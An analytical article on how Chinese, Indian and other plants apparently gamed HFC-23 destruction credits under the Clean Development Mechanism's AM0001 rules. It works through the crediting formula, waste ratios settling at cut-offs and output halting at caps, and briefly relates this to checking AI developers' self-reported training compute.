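# Statistical detection of HFC-23 credit gaming, and what it implies for checking AI developers' compute reports

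## How destroying HFC-23 earned carbon credits, and what the rules rewarded

Hydrofluorocarbon-23 (HFC-23) is a strong greenhouse gas that forms as unwanted waste when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as PTFE. In the 2000s the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) began issuing carbon credits to plants in developing countries that destroyed the gas instead of venting it. Destruction was cheap and the credits were valuable, so a plant could earn more from its waste than from its refrigerant. Around 2010 analysts argued that operators were running their plants to collect as many credits as possible. They cited published plant records in which waste stayed at the credited limit, output stopped at the yearly maximum, and plants ran more cleanly when no credits were available.

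The dispute is also relevant to AI regulation. Some laws now impose duties on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model, and developers report that amount themselves. An outsider reading such a report has roughly the same problem as readers of the refrigerant plants' records. The figures come from a party with something to gain, and the reader has to work out whether the figures themselves would reveal manipulation.

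### How the waste forms

A plant makes HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. Fluorine takes the place of two of the three chlorine atoms in each chloroform molecule:

CHCl₃ + 2 HF → CHClF₂ + 2 HCl

Some molecules go a step too far, lose the last chlorine as well, and come out as HFC-23:

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl

The waste ratio, w, is the mass of HFC-23 generated as a percentage of the mass of HCFC-22 produced. According to *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011), a technical paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), experts had put the usual range at 1.4 to 4.0%. Plants in the CDM reported ratios from 0.9 to 5.4%, a sixfold spread, although they all used the same reaction.

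Part of the spread comes from operators' choices. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written in 2010 by the technical advisers to the scheme's Executive Board, lists the plant's operating load, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating factors. That November, the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* added the design of the reactor and distillation column. Operators can adjust the load daily and change the catalyst occasionally, but they keep a reactor for years. A plant's history also matters. In a comparison of only nine plants by Carbon Market Watch (2010), "swing" plants, which could switch between HCFC-22 and the older CFC refrigerants, had ratios about half a percentage point higher than the others.

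Tuning the production process can reduce HFC-23 only so far. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, cite American plants that lowered their HFC-23 rates to between 1.5 and 3.0% this way, and one large, advanced plant that reached 1.37%. Destroying the rest requires a separate unit that captures the gas and breaks it down. Seventeen of the CDM plants burned it at 1,200 to 1,800 °C and two used a plasma arc. Either method can destroy more than 99.9% of the HFC-23 fed into it.

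Before the CDM, an operator had some reason to keep w low, because each molecule of HFC-23 meant one less molecule of HCFC-22 to sell and wasted fluorine the plant had paid for. But the operator had no reason to destroy the HFC-23 that the plant still produced. The gas is not toxic, few developing countries regulated it, and a destruction unit cost money and earned none, so plants vented it. HCFC and HFC production still generates large quantities of HFC-23. Governments reported 23,809 tonnes for 2024, before any destruction, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by TEAP, the technical panel of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

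### Who could earn credits, and what they had to publish

The CDM let industrialized countries meet part of their Kyoto targets by buying emission cuts made in developing countries. One credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. The buyer could then emit that tonne at home, so the counterfactual (what the plant would have done without credits) matters a great deal. If a plant earns a credit for destroying gas that it would not have produced without credits, no emission cut offsets the buyer's extra tonne.

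AM0001, the first crediting method that the CDM approved, set the rules for calculating HFC-23 credits. It grew out of a project at Ulsan in South Korea, and the Executive Board adopted it in July 2003. Fourteen months later the Board suspended it because of new information and asked the public for comments. UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005) reports that some respondents argued the credits would give producers in developing countries a strong reason to add HCFC-22 capacity. UNFCCC's *Options relating to implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2005) collects submissions in which Switzerland, Mexico, the European Community and others warned that owners of new plants might run them to maximize HFC-23, or might make refrigerant nobody wanted and vent the surplus, so the incentive was publicly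 known when the plants signed up.

The CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* excluded new plants. To qualify, a plant had to have operated for at least three years between the start of 2000 and the end of 2004, and to have kept running from 2005 until its project began. It also had to destroy the gas on the same site. Credits covered only destruction beyond what local law required, and most developing countries required none. Nineteen plants joined the scheme, with eleven in China, five in India, and one each in Argentina, Mexico and South Korea. By April 2011 they had received 277 million credits, 48% of all the credits the CDM had issued.

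In return they published a good deal. Each project filed a design document at registration, which gave the plant's yearly HCFC-22 output in the historical period, its historical waste ratios, and the measurements and assumptions behind them. Monitoring reports followed, often several a year, and a hired verifier checked each one before the Board issued credits. A report had to cover:

- the HFC-23 fed to the destruction unit, from two flow meters in parallel, with the lower reading counting
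- the purity of that gas, which the plant sampled monthly
- the HCFC-22 produced, month by month
- any HFC-23 sold
- the fuel, steam and electricity that the destruction unit used

Some of these figures were better checked than others. An accredited body calibrated the HFC-23 flow meters every six months, and staff had to check the meters' zero point weekly. The HCFC-22 figure came from the factory's own production records. Since w is the HFC-23 figure divided by the HCFC-22 figure, its numerator was much better checked than its denominator. The historical ratios were weaker still, because a plant without direct measurements could estimate them from a mass balance of carbon and fluorine. The Board complained in its 2010 summary that reports differed in format, terms and period length, and Munnings and colleagues had to drop five projects from their analysis because data on output or waste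 ratios were missing.

### Two limits and one formula

The early versions of AM0001 limited the ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant but not the output of refrigerant, so an operator could earn more by making more refrigerant. From the third version, in May 2005, the rules limited both. The CDM Executive Board said the purpose was "to exclude the possibility of manipulating the production process" to make more waste.

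The production cap was the plant's highest yearly HCFC-22 output in its last three years of operation from 2000 through 2004. For swing plants, the figure included CFC output, converted to an HCFC-22 equivalent.

The cut-off ratio was the plant's lowest yearly waste ratio in the three most recent years up to 2004, or 3% if that was lower. A plant without enough data got 1.5%. A much later version of the method lowered the limit to 1%. The most HFC-23 that could earn credits in a year was the cap multiplied by the cut-off, so a plant whose waste ratio was at or above its cut-off earned nothing for the waste from output beyond the cap.

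The output cap was based on a plant's highest-output year, while the cut-off for its HFC-23 ratio was the ratio in its cleanest year on record or 3%, whichever was lower. A plant that carried on as before would therefore seldom sit at its cut-off. Its ratio would usually vary above that level, and several plants had never got down to even 3%. In a growing market, its output would also continue to rise past the cap.

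How the limits combine became fully explicit only in May 2008, in the CDM Executive Board's *Guidance on accounting eligible HFC-23*. Leaving aside gas carried over in storage, the amount eligible in a year is the smallest of four quantities:

1. output × w, which is the HFC-23 the plant actually generated (less any it sold or vented)
2. output × cut-off
3. cap × cut-off
4. cap × w

The smallest of those four products is always the smaller output figure times the smaller ratio. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide under Kyoto accounting, so

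credits ≈ min(output, cap) × min(w, cut-off) × 11,700

The equation is approximate because the method also deducts the emissions from the destruction process, but these are only 3 or 4 tonnes, compared with 11,700.

According to a draft of the guidance by the CDM Meth Panel, the fourth quantity was not in AM0001 and was added to deal with plants whose ratio had fallen. For example, a plant with a cap of 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and a cut-off of 3% could earn credits for at most 300 tonnes of HFC-23. If it ran at 2%, under the older text it could make 15,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, generate 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn credits for all of it. Under the 2008 guidance, it would get credit for 10,000 × 2%, or 200 tonnes. After May 2008, an operator could therefore no longer make up for a lower ratio by producing more HCFC-22. Two early projects, at Gujarat in India and at Ulsan, had registered under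 the first versions of AM0001 and had no output cap.

Two details of timing matter when looking for traces of the limits in the data. Each project's crediting year began on its own start date rather than on 1 January, so the cap reset in June for one plant and in December for another. A seasonal dip in demand for air conditioners could not easily produce the same pattern. When a plant reported several times a year, the formula used running totals for the crediting year, so the ratio that counted was the average to date. An operator could therefore offset a low month with a high one.

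### What a tonne of refrigerant was worth

For each tonne of HCFC-22 it makes at w = 3%, a plant that has a 3% cut-off and is below its cap produces 30 kg of HFC-23 and earns 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits. At w = 1.1%, the average that the CDM Meth Panel found at one Chinese plant over five months, it produces 11 kg and earns about 129 credits.

The 2005 UNFCCC paper reported a market price for the refrigerant of US$1 to US$2 per kg, or $1,000 to $2,000 a tonne. It estimated that destroying HFC-23 cost $4 to $6 per kg, which is at most 51 cents per credit. *Instrumentation of HFC-23 emission reduction from the production of HCFC-22* (Wartmann, Hofman and de Jager, 2006) gives $0.2 to $0.6 per credit. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, the 2010 Carbon Market Watch request that set off the dispute, gives a running cost of about 8 cents per credit for a unit already built and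 paid for.

China, which had most of the plants, taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65% from 2005, so an operator there kept 35 cents of each dollar. The table shows both cases, using the highest of the 2005 destruction costs, $6 per kg.

| Income per tonne of HCFC-22, after destruction cost | w = 3% (351 credits) | w = 1.1% (129 credits) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit at $5, no tax | $1,575 | $578 |
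| Credit at $5, 65% tax | $434 | $159 |
| Credit at $10, no tax | $3,330 | $1,221 |
| Credit at $10, 65% tax | $1,049 | $384 |

At $10 a credit and a waste ratio of 3%, the credits from destroying the waste are worth more before tax than the product itself, anywhere in that price range. According to figures cited by Carbon Market Watch, the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell in 2008 from 15,000 to 8,000 renminbi a tonne, or to about $1,200. At that lower price, even the after-tax credit income of $1,049 a tonne would have nearly doubled a plant's revenue. Munnings and colleagues cite an initial investment of about $13.6 million for a destruction unit, which a plant with a 10,000-tonne cap and a 3% cut-off would cover with a little over a year of after-tax revenue at $10 a credit. Munnings and colleagues also report that every eligible plant joined, regardless of the tax.

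Whether a plant could profit from making HCFC-22 purely for the credits, and throwing the refrigerant away, depends heavily on the tax. Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, assumed in 2004 that HCFC-22 cost $1.70 per kg to make. If destroying the HFC-23 costs another $180 a tonne, credits alone cover the whole cost once they sell for about $5.40 each, or about $15.30 with the Chinese tax. The worst fear of 2005, that plants would produce only for the credits, was therefore quite realistic for an untaxed plant, but for a taxed one it required a strong carbon market. HCFC-22 also sometimes sold for more than $1.70 per kg. The 2011 UNFCCC paper calculated that at a price of $4 per kg, credits at $10 would bring in only three quarters as much as the refrigerant.

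### Why profit peaks at both limits

Consider a plant whose HCFC-22 output is fixed below the cap, so that only its ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 varies. While that ratio is below the cut-off, each extra kilogram of HFC-23 earns 11.7 credits, worth $117 at $10 a credit, or $41 after the Chinese tax. That kilogram costs the operator about $6 to destroy, plus a little hydrogen fluoride and, going by molecular weight, 1.24 kg of lost HCFC-22 worth at most $2.50. More waste therefore means more profit below the cut-off. Above it, an extra kilogram earns no credits and costs the operator up to about $8.50.

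The result is a peak exactly at the cut-off, steep on the low side and shallow on the high side. No operator controls w perfectly, and missing low is much worse than missing high, so we would expect a sensible operator to aim a little above the cut-off.

China's tax weakens the incentive to generate more HFC-23 but doesn't reverse it. The incentive would reverse only if the credit price fell below about $2, at which point, on these figures, the operator's 35% share would no longer cover the cost of destruction and lost product. Above that price, operators in China have the same incentive as those in India or Mexico, but a weaker one.

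Output works differently because it also depends on the refrigerant's market price. Below the cap, another tonne of HCFC-22 earns its selling price plus the credit income in the table. Above the cap, at a plant running at its cut-off or higher, it earns only its selling price. If that price exceeds the cost of making the extra tonne, the operator keeps producing past the cap but earns no more credits for the waste. If the price is lower than the cost, but the credits more than cover the difference, the operator does best by producing up to the cap and then stopping.

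From this follow four patterns that one should find in the reports if operators follow the money.

**Each plant's waste ratio should sit at or just above its own cut-off.** The pattern should be clearest in the average over the crediting year. Plants with different cut-offs should settle at different ratios, which a shared physical optimum would not explain.

A profit-seeking operator's yearly output should match the cap only if the market for HCFC-22 is weak. In a strong market, the same operator would produce more than the cap, so exceeding it doesn't prove that a plant's operator was indifferent to credits.

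Production stops or drops sharply once the plant reaches the cap, then picks up when the next crediting year begins. This pattern would be visible in daily or monthly figures but not in a yearly total. The date of the stop should depend on the plant's own crediting year.

**The ratio falls when no credits are available.** Without credits, the only reason to keep w low is to save refrigerant, and the savings are small. Going from 3% to 1.5% saves 15 kg of HFC-23 per tonne, or $19 to $37 worth of refrigerant. An operator might not bother, so we could infer little from an unchanged ratio. A fall would be much more informative, because it would show that the plant could have run cleaner all along.

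The 2008 guidance complicates the last of these. Its fourth quantity uses the plant's average ratio over the whole crediting year, including production after the cap. Suppose a plant with a 10,000-tonne cap runs at 3% until it reaches the cap, then makes another 2,000 tonnes at 1.5%. Its average for the year drops to 2.75%, and its eligible waste falls from 300 tonnes to 275. It loses 292,500 credits, which the Board would recover from later issuances. Only a plant that had run well above its cut-off earlier in the year could lower w afterwards without losing credits. The guidance gave other plants one more reason to stop production at the cap. Periods before a project's credits began, or after they lost their value, are therefore a cleaner test than the weeks after a cap.

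### Running the plant to the rule, or writing down the wrong numbers

An operator could produce these patterns in a monitoring report in two ways. It can game the rule by actually running the plant at 3%, stopping at the cap, and reporting both truthfully. Or it can misreport, stating numbers that differ from what happened.

Gaming broke none of the limits in AM0001. The method capped the ratio that could earn credits but did not require plants to run below the cap, and the Board's advisers recorded in 2010 that judging operators for optimizing their revenue was outside their remit. The harm is that some credits do not represent a real cut in emissions. If a plant would have run at 1.1% on its own and runs at 3% for the money, 222 of its 351 credits per tonne are for gas it made only to destroy. Even if the plant releases no extra HFC-23, emissions rise in Europe or Japan, where the buyers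 use the credits.

The crediting formula indicates which figures an operator would gain by misreporting. An operator below both limits is paid for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, so it gains by overstating the metered quantity of HFC-23. An operator whose true ratio is above the cut-off gains by overstating HCFC-22 output, up to the cap. One with output above the cap and a low ratio gains by understating output, because that raises w. The last two manipulations rely on the factory's own production records, which are easier to falsify than the metered data. Done carefully, each leaves the reported ratio close to the cut-off or the reported output close to the cap, as gaming does. Bunching at a limit can therefore show that the limit influenced the reported figure, but not whether the operator adjusted the plant or falsified the records.

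Other entries in the report might expose a false figure. If a plant reports destroying gas it never made, its fuel, steam and electricity use should be too low for the amount claimed, and a plant that hides output still has to sell it to someone. An operator who games the rules leaves no such mismatch, because everything in the report is true.

The CDM Executive Board's 2010 summary also notes that nothing in AM0001 stopped an operator from measuring the HFC-23 concentration of the waste stream several times and using the most attractive result. Each reading would be real, but selecting among them would still move the reported ratio towards the cut-off, even if nobody altered the plant or invented a figure.

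## Waste ratios and output that matched the crediting limits

In March 2010 CDM Watch, the environmental group now called Carbon Market Watch, asked the UN to rewrite AM0001 and supported the request by comparing what the plants had reported with what the rules paid for. Until then, people had suspected operators of chasing credits mostly because of the size of the incentive. Lambert Schneider, who did the analysis for the group, published a journal version the following year, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011). He used the same kind of records and reached the same conclusions, so the article is not an independent check on the first analysis.

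Accounts of the request differ slightly. UNFCCC's *AM_REV_0186* (2010), the entry in the UN's register, dates it 8 March and names DNV, a certification company, as the submitter, presumably because such requests had to go through an accredited verifier. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010), a campaign group's reply to the World Bank's defence of the projects, gives the date as April in the main text but 8 March in a footnote.

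Carbon Market Watch took its data from the plants' own design documents, for all 19 registered projects, and monitoring reports, for the 17 projects that had received credits by 10 February 2010. A total of 163 reports (162 in one passage) had figures for both HFC-23 and HCFC-22. Successive reports from one plant tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to 17 observations than to 163.

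### Ratios that settled at the cut-off

The plants' waste ratios differed widely before the credits began. Eighteen of the 19 design documents gave yearly ratios for 2000 to 2004. The lowest was 1.64%, at the project with UN registration number 1105, and the highest was 5.44%, at project 193, both in 2003. The mean was 3.15%. Munnings and colleagues, who re-collected the figures, list project 193 at 5.80% in 2002, so the true range was a little wider.

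Under the CDM, most plants held much steadier. Carbon Market Watch described the 17 plants with credits as follows:

- Eleven (projects 11, 193, 232, 306, 549, 550, 767, 807, 838, 868 and 1194) ran exactly at their cut-off ratio or just above it.
- Projects 151 and 1105 ran above their cut-offs while they could earn credits, and well below in periods when they could not.
- Projects 1, 3 and 115 moved above and below their cut-offs.
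- Project 449 was below its cut-off in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one.

The Environmental Investigation Agency counts 13 plants at or just above their cut-offs but does not list them. Adding projects 151 and 1105 to the eleven would give 13.

The submission argued that so many plants were very unlikely to land just above their cut-offs by chance, because most of them had varied much more between 2000 and 2004, but it offered no calculation. For nine of the eleven plants, the yearly ratios that Munnings and colleagues compiled show how far each plant had to move. The cut-offs below were calculated by applying the rule to those ratios. Each is the lowest ratio of the three years, or 3% if that is lower.

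| Project | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Cut-off | 2004 ratio above cut-off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.03% | 2.86% | 2.95% | 2.86% | 0.09 points |
| 193 | 5.80% | 5.44% | 4.06% | 3.00% | 1.06 |
| 232 | 2.59% | 2.47% | 2.37% | 2.37% | 0 |
| 306 | 3.62% | 3.54% | 2.88% | 2.88% | 0 |
| 549 | 3.83% | 3.39% | 3.88% | 3.00% | 0.88 |
| 550 | 3.03% | 3.06% | 3.05% | 3.00% | 0.05 |
| 767 | 3.20% | 3.16% | 3.10% | 3.00% | 0.10 |
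| 868 | 3.11% | 3.05% | 3.01% | 3.00% | 0.01 |
| 1194 | 3.14% | 3.33% | 2.96% | 2.96% | 0 |

In 2004, seven of the nine plants already had waste ratios within a tenth of a percentage point of their future cut-offs. The rule used each plant's lowest year, which was usually the last one because most ratios were falling. Project 868's ratio was 3.01% in 2004. If its operator had changed nothing, the plant would have kept running just above a 3% cut-off, and its reports would have looked the same as those of a plant whose operator was deliberately keeping the ratio there.

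Some of these plants' waste ratios had varied little before. Project 550's stayed between 3.03 and 3.06% for three years. The argument from reduced variation works well for projects 193, 306, 549 and 1194, whose ratios had ranged over 0.37 to 1.74 percentage points, but it is weak for projects 550, 767 and 868.

Projects 193 and 549 are the clearest cases. They cut their waste ratios by about a quarter, from 4.06% and 3.88%, and both stopped just above 3%, a crediting limit that had nothing to do with either plant's equipment. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) describes the limit as a crude compromise by the Executive Board. The chemical company DuPont wanted to credit only the world's best practice, about 1.3%, but project developers said their plants could not match it. The Board settled on a rough average for developing countries when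 it had data from only two plants.

Some of the fall at these two plants may reflect better measurement, since operators could estimate their historical ratios from a mass balance but had to meter the gas once they joined. But it would be a coincidence if better measurement alone produced the same 3% ratio at two different plants.

### Plants that cleaned up and then stopped

Several operators had reduced their waste, although critics often describe the scandal as if operators had increased it to earn more. The more accurate charge is that they stopped reducing it at the cut-off when they could have gone lower.

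Project 306, the Changshu 3F plant in China, is a good example. In 2006 the World Bank contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from this plant and one other for €775 million. Its waste ratio was 3.62% in 2002 and 3.54% in 2003, then fell to 2.88% in 2004, which became its cut-off. The plant's design document, as quoted by the Environmental Investigation Agency, said the project would probably destroy more HFC-23 than it could get credits for, and presented the surplus as an extra benefit to the global environment. The ratio was then 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in each year from 2008 to 2010.

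The yearly figures don't support the Agency's description of this as a reduction that the operator made almost as soon as it had CDM approval. The ratio fell by two thirds of a point in 2004, and the project didn't register until August 2006. Afterwards, the ratio stayed within 0.02 points of its new level in each of the four years reported.

The project expected 10.4 million credits a year, which corresponds to about 890 tonnes of HFC-23, or a production cap of roughly 31,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. With output at the cap and a ratio of 2.89 or 2.90%, the plant would generate only 3 to 6 tonnes of HFC-23 a year that earned no credits. At its 2002 and 2003 ratios, this surplus would have been over 200 tonnes. If the ratio had instead dropped a tenth of a point below the cut-off, the plant would have lost about 360,000 credits a year, worth about €2.2 million before tax at the roughly €6 per credit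 that the World Bank had agreed to pay. An operator who understood these numbers would probably keep the ratio slightly above the cut-off.

The wider trend loosely fits this reading. Across the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, the mean ratio fell from 3.25% in 2002 to 2.95% in 2004, with project 193 responsible for about half of the drop. By 2012 the average, weighted by output, was 2.83%. The mean cut-off for the same plants, below which they would have earned fewer credits, works out at 2.75%. The ratio therefore fell by about 0.3 points in the two years before crediting and by only about 0.1 in the next eight, ending just above the cut-off.

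Carbon Market Watch had also found a decline and attributed it to technical progress that AM0001 did not account for, though it noted in a footnote that the trend was weaker in an unweighted average than in a weighted one. Diminishing returns could also slow such a decline. But some plants had gone below 3% before they could earn credits for their waste. Project 1105 ran at 1.64 to 1.87% from 2002 to 2004, and project 232 got down to 2.37%, so 3% was not the lowest rate technically possible in the industry, though particular plants may have found it hard to go lower.

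At some plants, the waste ratio sometimes rose. Projects 151 and 1105 ran at higher ratios when they could earn credits than when they could not, and the operator of project 449 may have raised its ratio after the first monitoring report. Carbon Market Watch asked whether project 449's managers first ran the plant normally and then realized what the waste was worth. That is possible, but the evidence is a single report of a low ratio at the start of the project, when the staff may still have been getting used to the new equipment.

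The submission suggested that the operators of the three exceptions, projects 1, 3 and 115, might not have known about the incentive or might not have wanted to exploit it. It is hard to believe that the operator of project 1, the plant in Gujarat, did not know about it, because credits brought in 88% of the plant owner's revenue in 2007, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

Projects 1 and 3 were also the two early projects with no production cap, but the early rules still limited the ratio that could earn credits, so these plants too lost money when their ratios fell below the limit. They were in India and South Korea, so they did not pay China's 65% tax. They had more to gain from each extra kilogram of HFC-23 than any Chinese plant, yet they held their ratios less steadily, so the size of the incentive alone did not determine how a plant ran. Their operators may have been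 unable to control the process that closely, or may have chosen not to.

These ratios also cannot distinguish deliberate changes in how a plant ran from altered records. At a plant with output below its cap, overstating HCFC-22 production by about a fifth would turn a true ratio of 3.5% into a reported 2.89%.

### Output that ended at the cap

The second part of the submission compared each plant's yearly HCFC-22 output with its production cap. In many years, output was 100% of the cap or a few per cent more. Projects 115 and 807 produced less than their caps for several years.

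The CDM Meth Panel reviewed the monitoring reports in June 2010 and reported its own count. The table compares the two descriptions and gives the conditions under which an operator who cared only about profit would behave as each describes.

| Yearly output | Carbon Market Watch | CDM Meth Panel | When this would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cap | Projects 115 and 807, in several years | 2 plants | The plant cannot make more, or an extra tonne loses money even with credits |
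| At the cap | Very frequent, at 100% or slightly more | 12 plants | Refrigerant sells for less than it costs to make, and credits cover the gap |
| Above the cap | Some years at some plants | 6 plants | Refrigerant is worth making without credits |

The panel's numbers add up to 20, although its note says 22 projects were registered. Carbon Market Watch counted 19, as did the panel's later study for the CDM Executive Board. Munnings and colleagues reached 20 by counting the Ulsan plant twice, because it had used two versions of the crediting method, and the panel may have done the same. The discrepancy is too small to change the finding that more than half of the plants finished at the cap.

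Project 807 was one of the eleven plants with waste ratios at or just above their cut-offs, so it earned the maximum credits for each tonne of HCFC-22, but it made fewer tonnes than it could have earned credits for. Its operator may have found it easier to hold the ratio steady than to make or sell more refrigerant.

According to the submission, a plant below its cap could have raised output just for the credits and vented the unwanted HCFC-22. In a follow-up note, *REV0186* (2010), Carbon Market Watch judged this unlikely because even surplus refrigerant could be sold. Plants outside the CDM made about two thirds of the world's supply, so extra output from CDM plants would more probably have taken sales from them. The group also called the cap relatively generous because a plant could produce more than its normal output and still be under the cap.

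### Project 767 and its daily record

Yearly totals can only show that a plant finished at its cap. The submission had daily figures for one plant, Project 767, which belonged to the Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute of Chemical Industry in China. The plant produced a fairly constant 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap. Its operators then cut production, and in April 2008 they shut the plant down. They resumed on 1 May, when the new crediting year began.

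The timing is consistent with the project's other figures. Its forecast of 2.1 million credits a year, at a 3% cut-off, corresponds to a cap of about 6,000 tonnes. A plant making 17.5 tonnes a day would reach that cap after 343 days, in early April.

This is much stronger evidence than a yearly total that happens to equal the cap. Between 30 April and 1 May, the income from credits goes from zero to its full value, while nothing changes in the refrigerant market. If the managers stopped because HCFC-22 was not worth making without credits, it was probably not worth making in the other eleven months either, and the credits were paying for refrigerant that the plant would not otherwise have produced. Scheduled maintenance would weaken that inference, because a manager who must close the plant for a few weeks each year would sensibly choose weeks in which output earned no credits. The manager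 would then be timing the halt to the crediting calendar without producing anything extra.

The plant most likely did stop production in April 2008, which makes this a case of gaming rather than misreporting. The Board's guidance gave some operators a further reason to stop at the cap, but it was issued in May 2008, after this halt. The operator is also unlikely to have falsified its output figures, because with the waste ratio at or above its cut-off, it had nothing to gain by hiding output beyond the cap. Moving that output on paper into the next year would have been pointless too, since the plant filled its cap early anyway.

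Project 767 is one plant, however, and by early 2010 it had completed only two crediting years. Munnings and colleagues compared it with project 838, which also started in May 2007 and had the same April year-end, and found no such dips in project 838's output. They added that production at project 767 varied enough that the low months could be due to chance or maintenance. Chance could explain a low April, but it does not explain well why production resumed on the first day of the crediting year. Project 838 was among the eleven plants with waste ratios at or just above their cut-offs. Its operator may have responded to that limit but not to the one on output, which would make sense if the plant could sell its refrigerant at a profit.

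Munnings and colleagues also searched elsewhere for similar halts, which they defined as monthly output falling below a quarter of its average once a plant had reached the cap. Of 12 plants, only projects 767 and 151 met that test. This seems hard to reconcile with the Meth Panel's statement that twelve plants "stop the production" at the cap. The panel gave neither data nor a criterion for that statement.

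The two counts may measure different things. An operator who knows the cap in advance can spread production over the year so that the total reaches the cap on the last day. Such a plant would meet its cap every year without visibly halting production. Projects 767 and 151 would then be the plants that reached their caps early. If so, yearly totals are better than monthly ones for estimating how many plants followed the cap, while daily figures are better evidence of why they did.

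### How far the output evidence reaches

Schneider concluded in the article's abstract that the total amount of HCFC-22 "appears to be determined mainly by CDM rules". In the body of the article, he made the narrower claim that the rules determined output "in these cases", in a sentence that Calel (2011) quotes with approval in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*. The evidence supports the narrower claim. By the Meth Panel's count, eight of the 20 plants finished above or below their caps, and for six of those the refrigerant market seems to have been reason enough to keep producing.

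Calel's own contribution was to explain why the Board would pay a plant even if it knew that the plant operated only for the CDM credits. Once the plant is running, refusing the credits means that the operator vents the HFC-23, which is worse for the climate than paying for its destruction. The Board therefore pays, and operators who foresee this have no reason to take a threat of refusal seriously. In Calel's model, better monitoring does not solve the problem, because the Board already has the information and pays anyway.

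Carbon Market Watch also cited the sharp fall in the Chinese price of HCFC-22 in 2008. A trade magazine reported that raw materials were becoming more expensive at the time, and two factories told the magazine that production was no longer profitable. Carbon Market Watch suggested that CDM plants were making HCFC-22 to earn credits, and that this was depressing the price.

This is weak support, because the price could have fallen for other reasons. Production for refrigeration and similar uses in developing countries had peaked in 2007, a US ban on importing appliances that used HCFC-22 was due in January 2010, and the world economy was entering a financial crisis. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that the price then doubled between 2009 and 2010, from about 7,000 to 14,000 yuan, while the same plants were still earning credits under the same caps. This recovery is difficult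 to explain if the credits had caused the fall. The price series is also unreliable, because the Agency calls 14,000 yuan a record high, but Carbon Market Watch's figures put the price at 15,000 before the 2008 fall.

The low price is more useful for understanding the halts, which make sense only if refrigerant sold for less than it cost to make. The Agency put the cost of raw materials for a tonne of HCFC-22 at about €1,026 at 2010 prices. If they cost about as much in 2008, that year's lowest price of 8,000 renminbi a tonne would not have covered them.

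### Whether operators inflated the limits

A plant could also gain by raising the limits themselves. The production cap was based on output between 2000 and 2004, so an operator who produced more in those years, or claimed to, could earn more credits in every later year. Wara looked for signs of this two years before the CDM Watch submission.

Wara took the CDM plants whose baseline figures covered several years and compared their output growth with market analysts' forecast for developing countries. Output at these plants grew by about 25% a year from 2002 to 2004, against a forecast of 16.5%. Wara thought manufacturers had probably added capacity at existing plants to benefit from the CDM, but called the evidence circumstantial and said public information was not enough to tell whether demand or the prospect of credits had driven the increase.

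The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the forecast was too low for the whole industry. Carbon Market Watch gives developing countries' HCFC-22 production as 117,000 tonnes in 2000, 175,000 in 2002 and 542,000 in 2008. Production therefore grew 22% a year from 2000 to 2002, before AM0001 existed, and 21% a year from 2000 to 2008, so 25% is not remarkable. Wara also noted that swing plants could easily shift from other gases to HCFC-22. Switching from a CFC would raise HCFC-22 output without raising the cap much, because the cap already included CFC production.

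Timing is another difficulty. The Board approved AM0001 in July 2003 but did not introduce the production cap until May 2005, after the baseline years had ended. Munnings and colleagues argue that the 2003 announcement gave managers a year or more to increase output. Managers could have done so, but only by guessing that the Board would later reward high output in exactly those years.

Owners could have inflated the figures on paper without such foresight. When the 12 projects that Munnings and colleagues studied were registered, between March 2006 and April 2009, their owners knew precisely how past output would translate into credits, and the historical figures came from the factories' own records. Carbon Market Watch compared such figures with government reports. Thirteen plants claimed in their design documents to have made 147,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2002, while governments had reported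 175,000 tonnes that year for all developing countries. That left about 28,000 tonnes for at least eight other plants, an average of at most 3,500 tonnes each, compared with more than 11,000 for the thirteen.

The group found this questionable, and it would be consistent with owners overstating their past production. But governments may have understated the national totals. Five of the eight plants were also swing plants, which could make CFCs as well, so their HCFC-22 output may have been small.

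The evidence suggests that operators did not inflate their waste ratios. Wara observed that the historical ratios averaged 2.99%, almost exactly the maximum that the rules would credit, and thought operators might have been aiming for it. But Munnings and colleagues found that nine of the 12 plants they studied lowered their ratios between 2003 and 2004, while three raised them.

They also calculated that total HFC-23 at these plants grew by 29.4% from 2002 to 2004, slightly less than the 31.3% forecast for developing countries. This suggests that operators were not trying to make their plants look more polluting. The plants may still have raised their HCFC-22 output, which alone determines the cap. That output almost certainly grew faster than the waste, because waste ratios fell at ten of the 12 plants.

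The owner of Project 306 gave up about 430,000 credits a year by reporting a waste ratio of 2.88% for 2004 instead of 3% or more. Anyone inflating the plant's baseline, whether by changing how the reactor ran or by falsifying records, would have avoided a ratio that low.

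## What plants did when the incentive was absent or changed

A plant's HFC-23 ratio may sit at its cut-off because the operator wants the credits, or because the cut-off was based on the plant's own past ratios. Comparing the same plant with and without credits removes much of that ambiguity, because the value of the waste changes while the reactor, staff, meters and refrigerant market stay much the same. The comparison also lets us estimate what the ratio would have been without credits, whereas from bunching at 3% we can infer only that the limit mattered.

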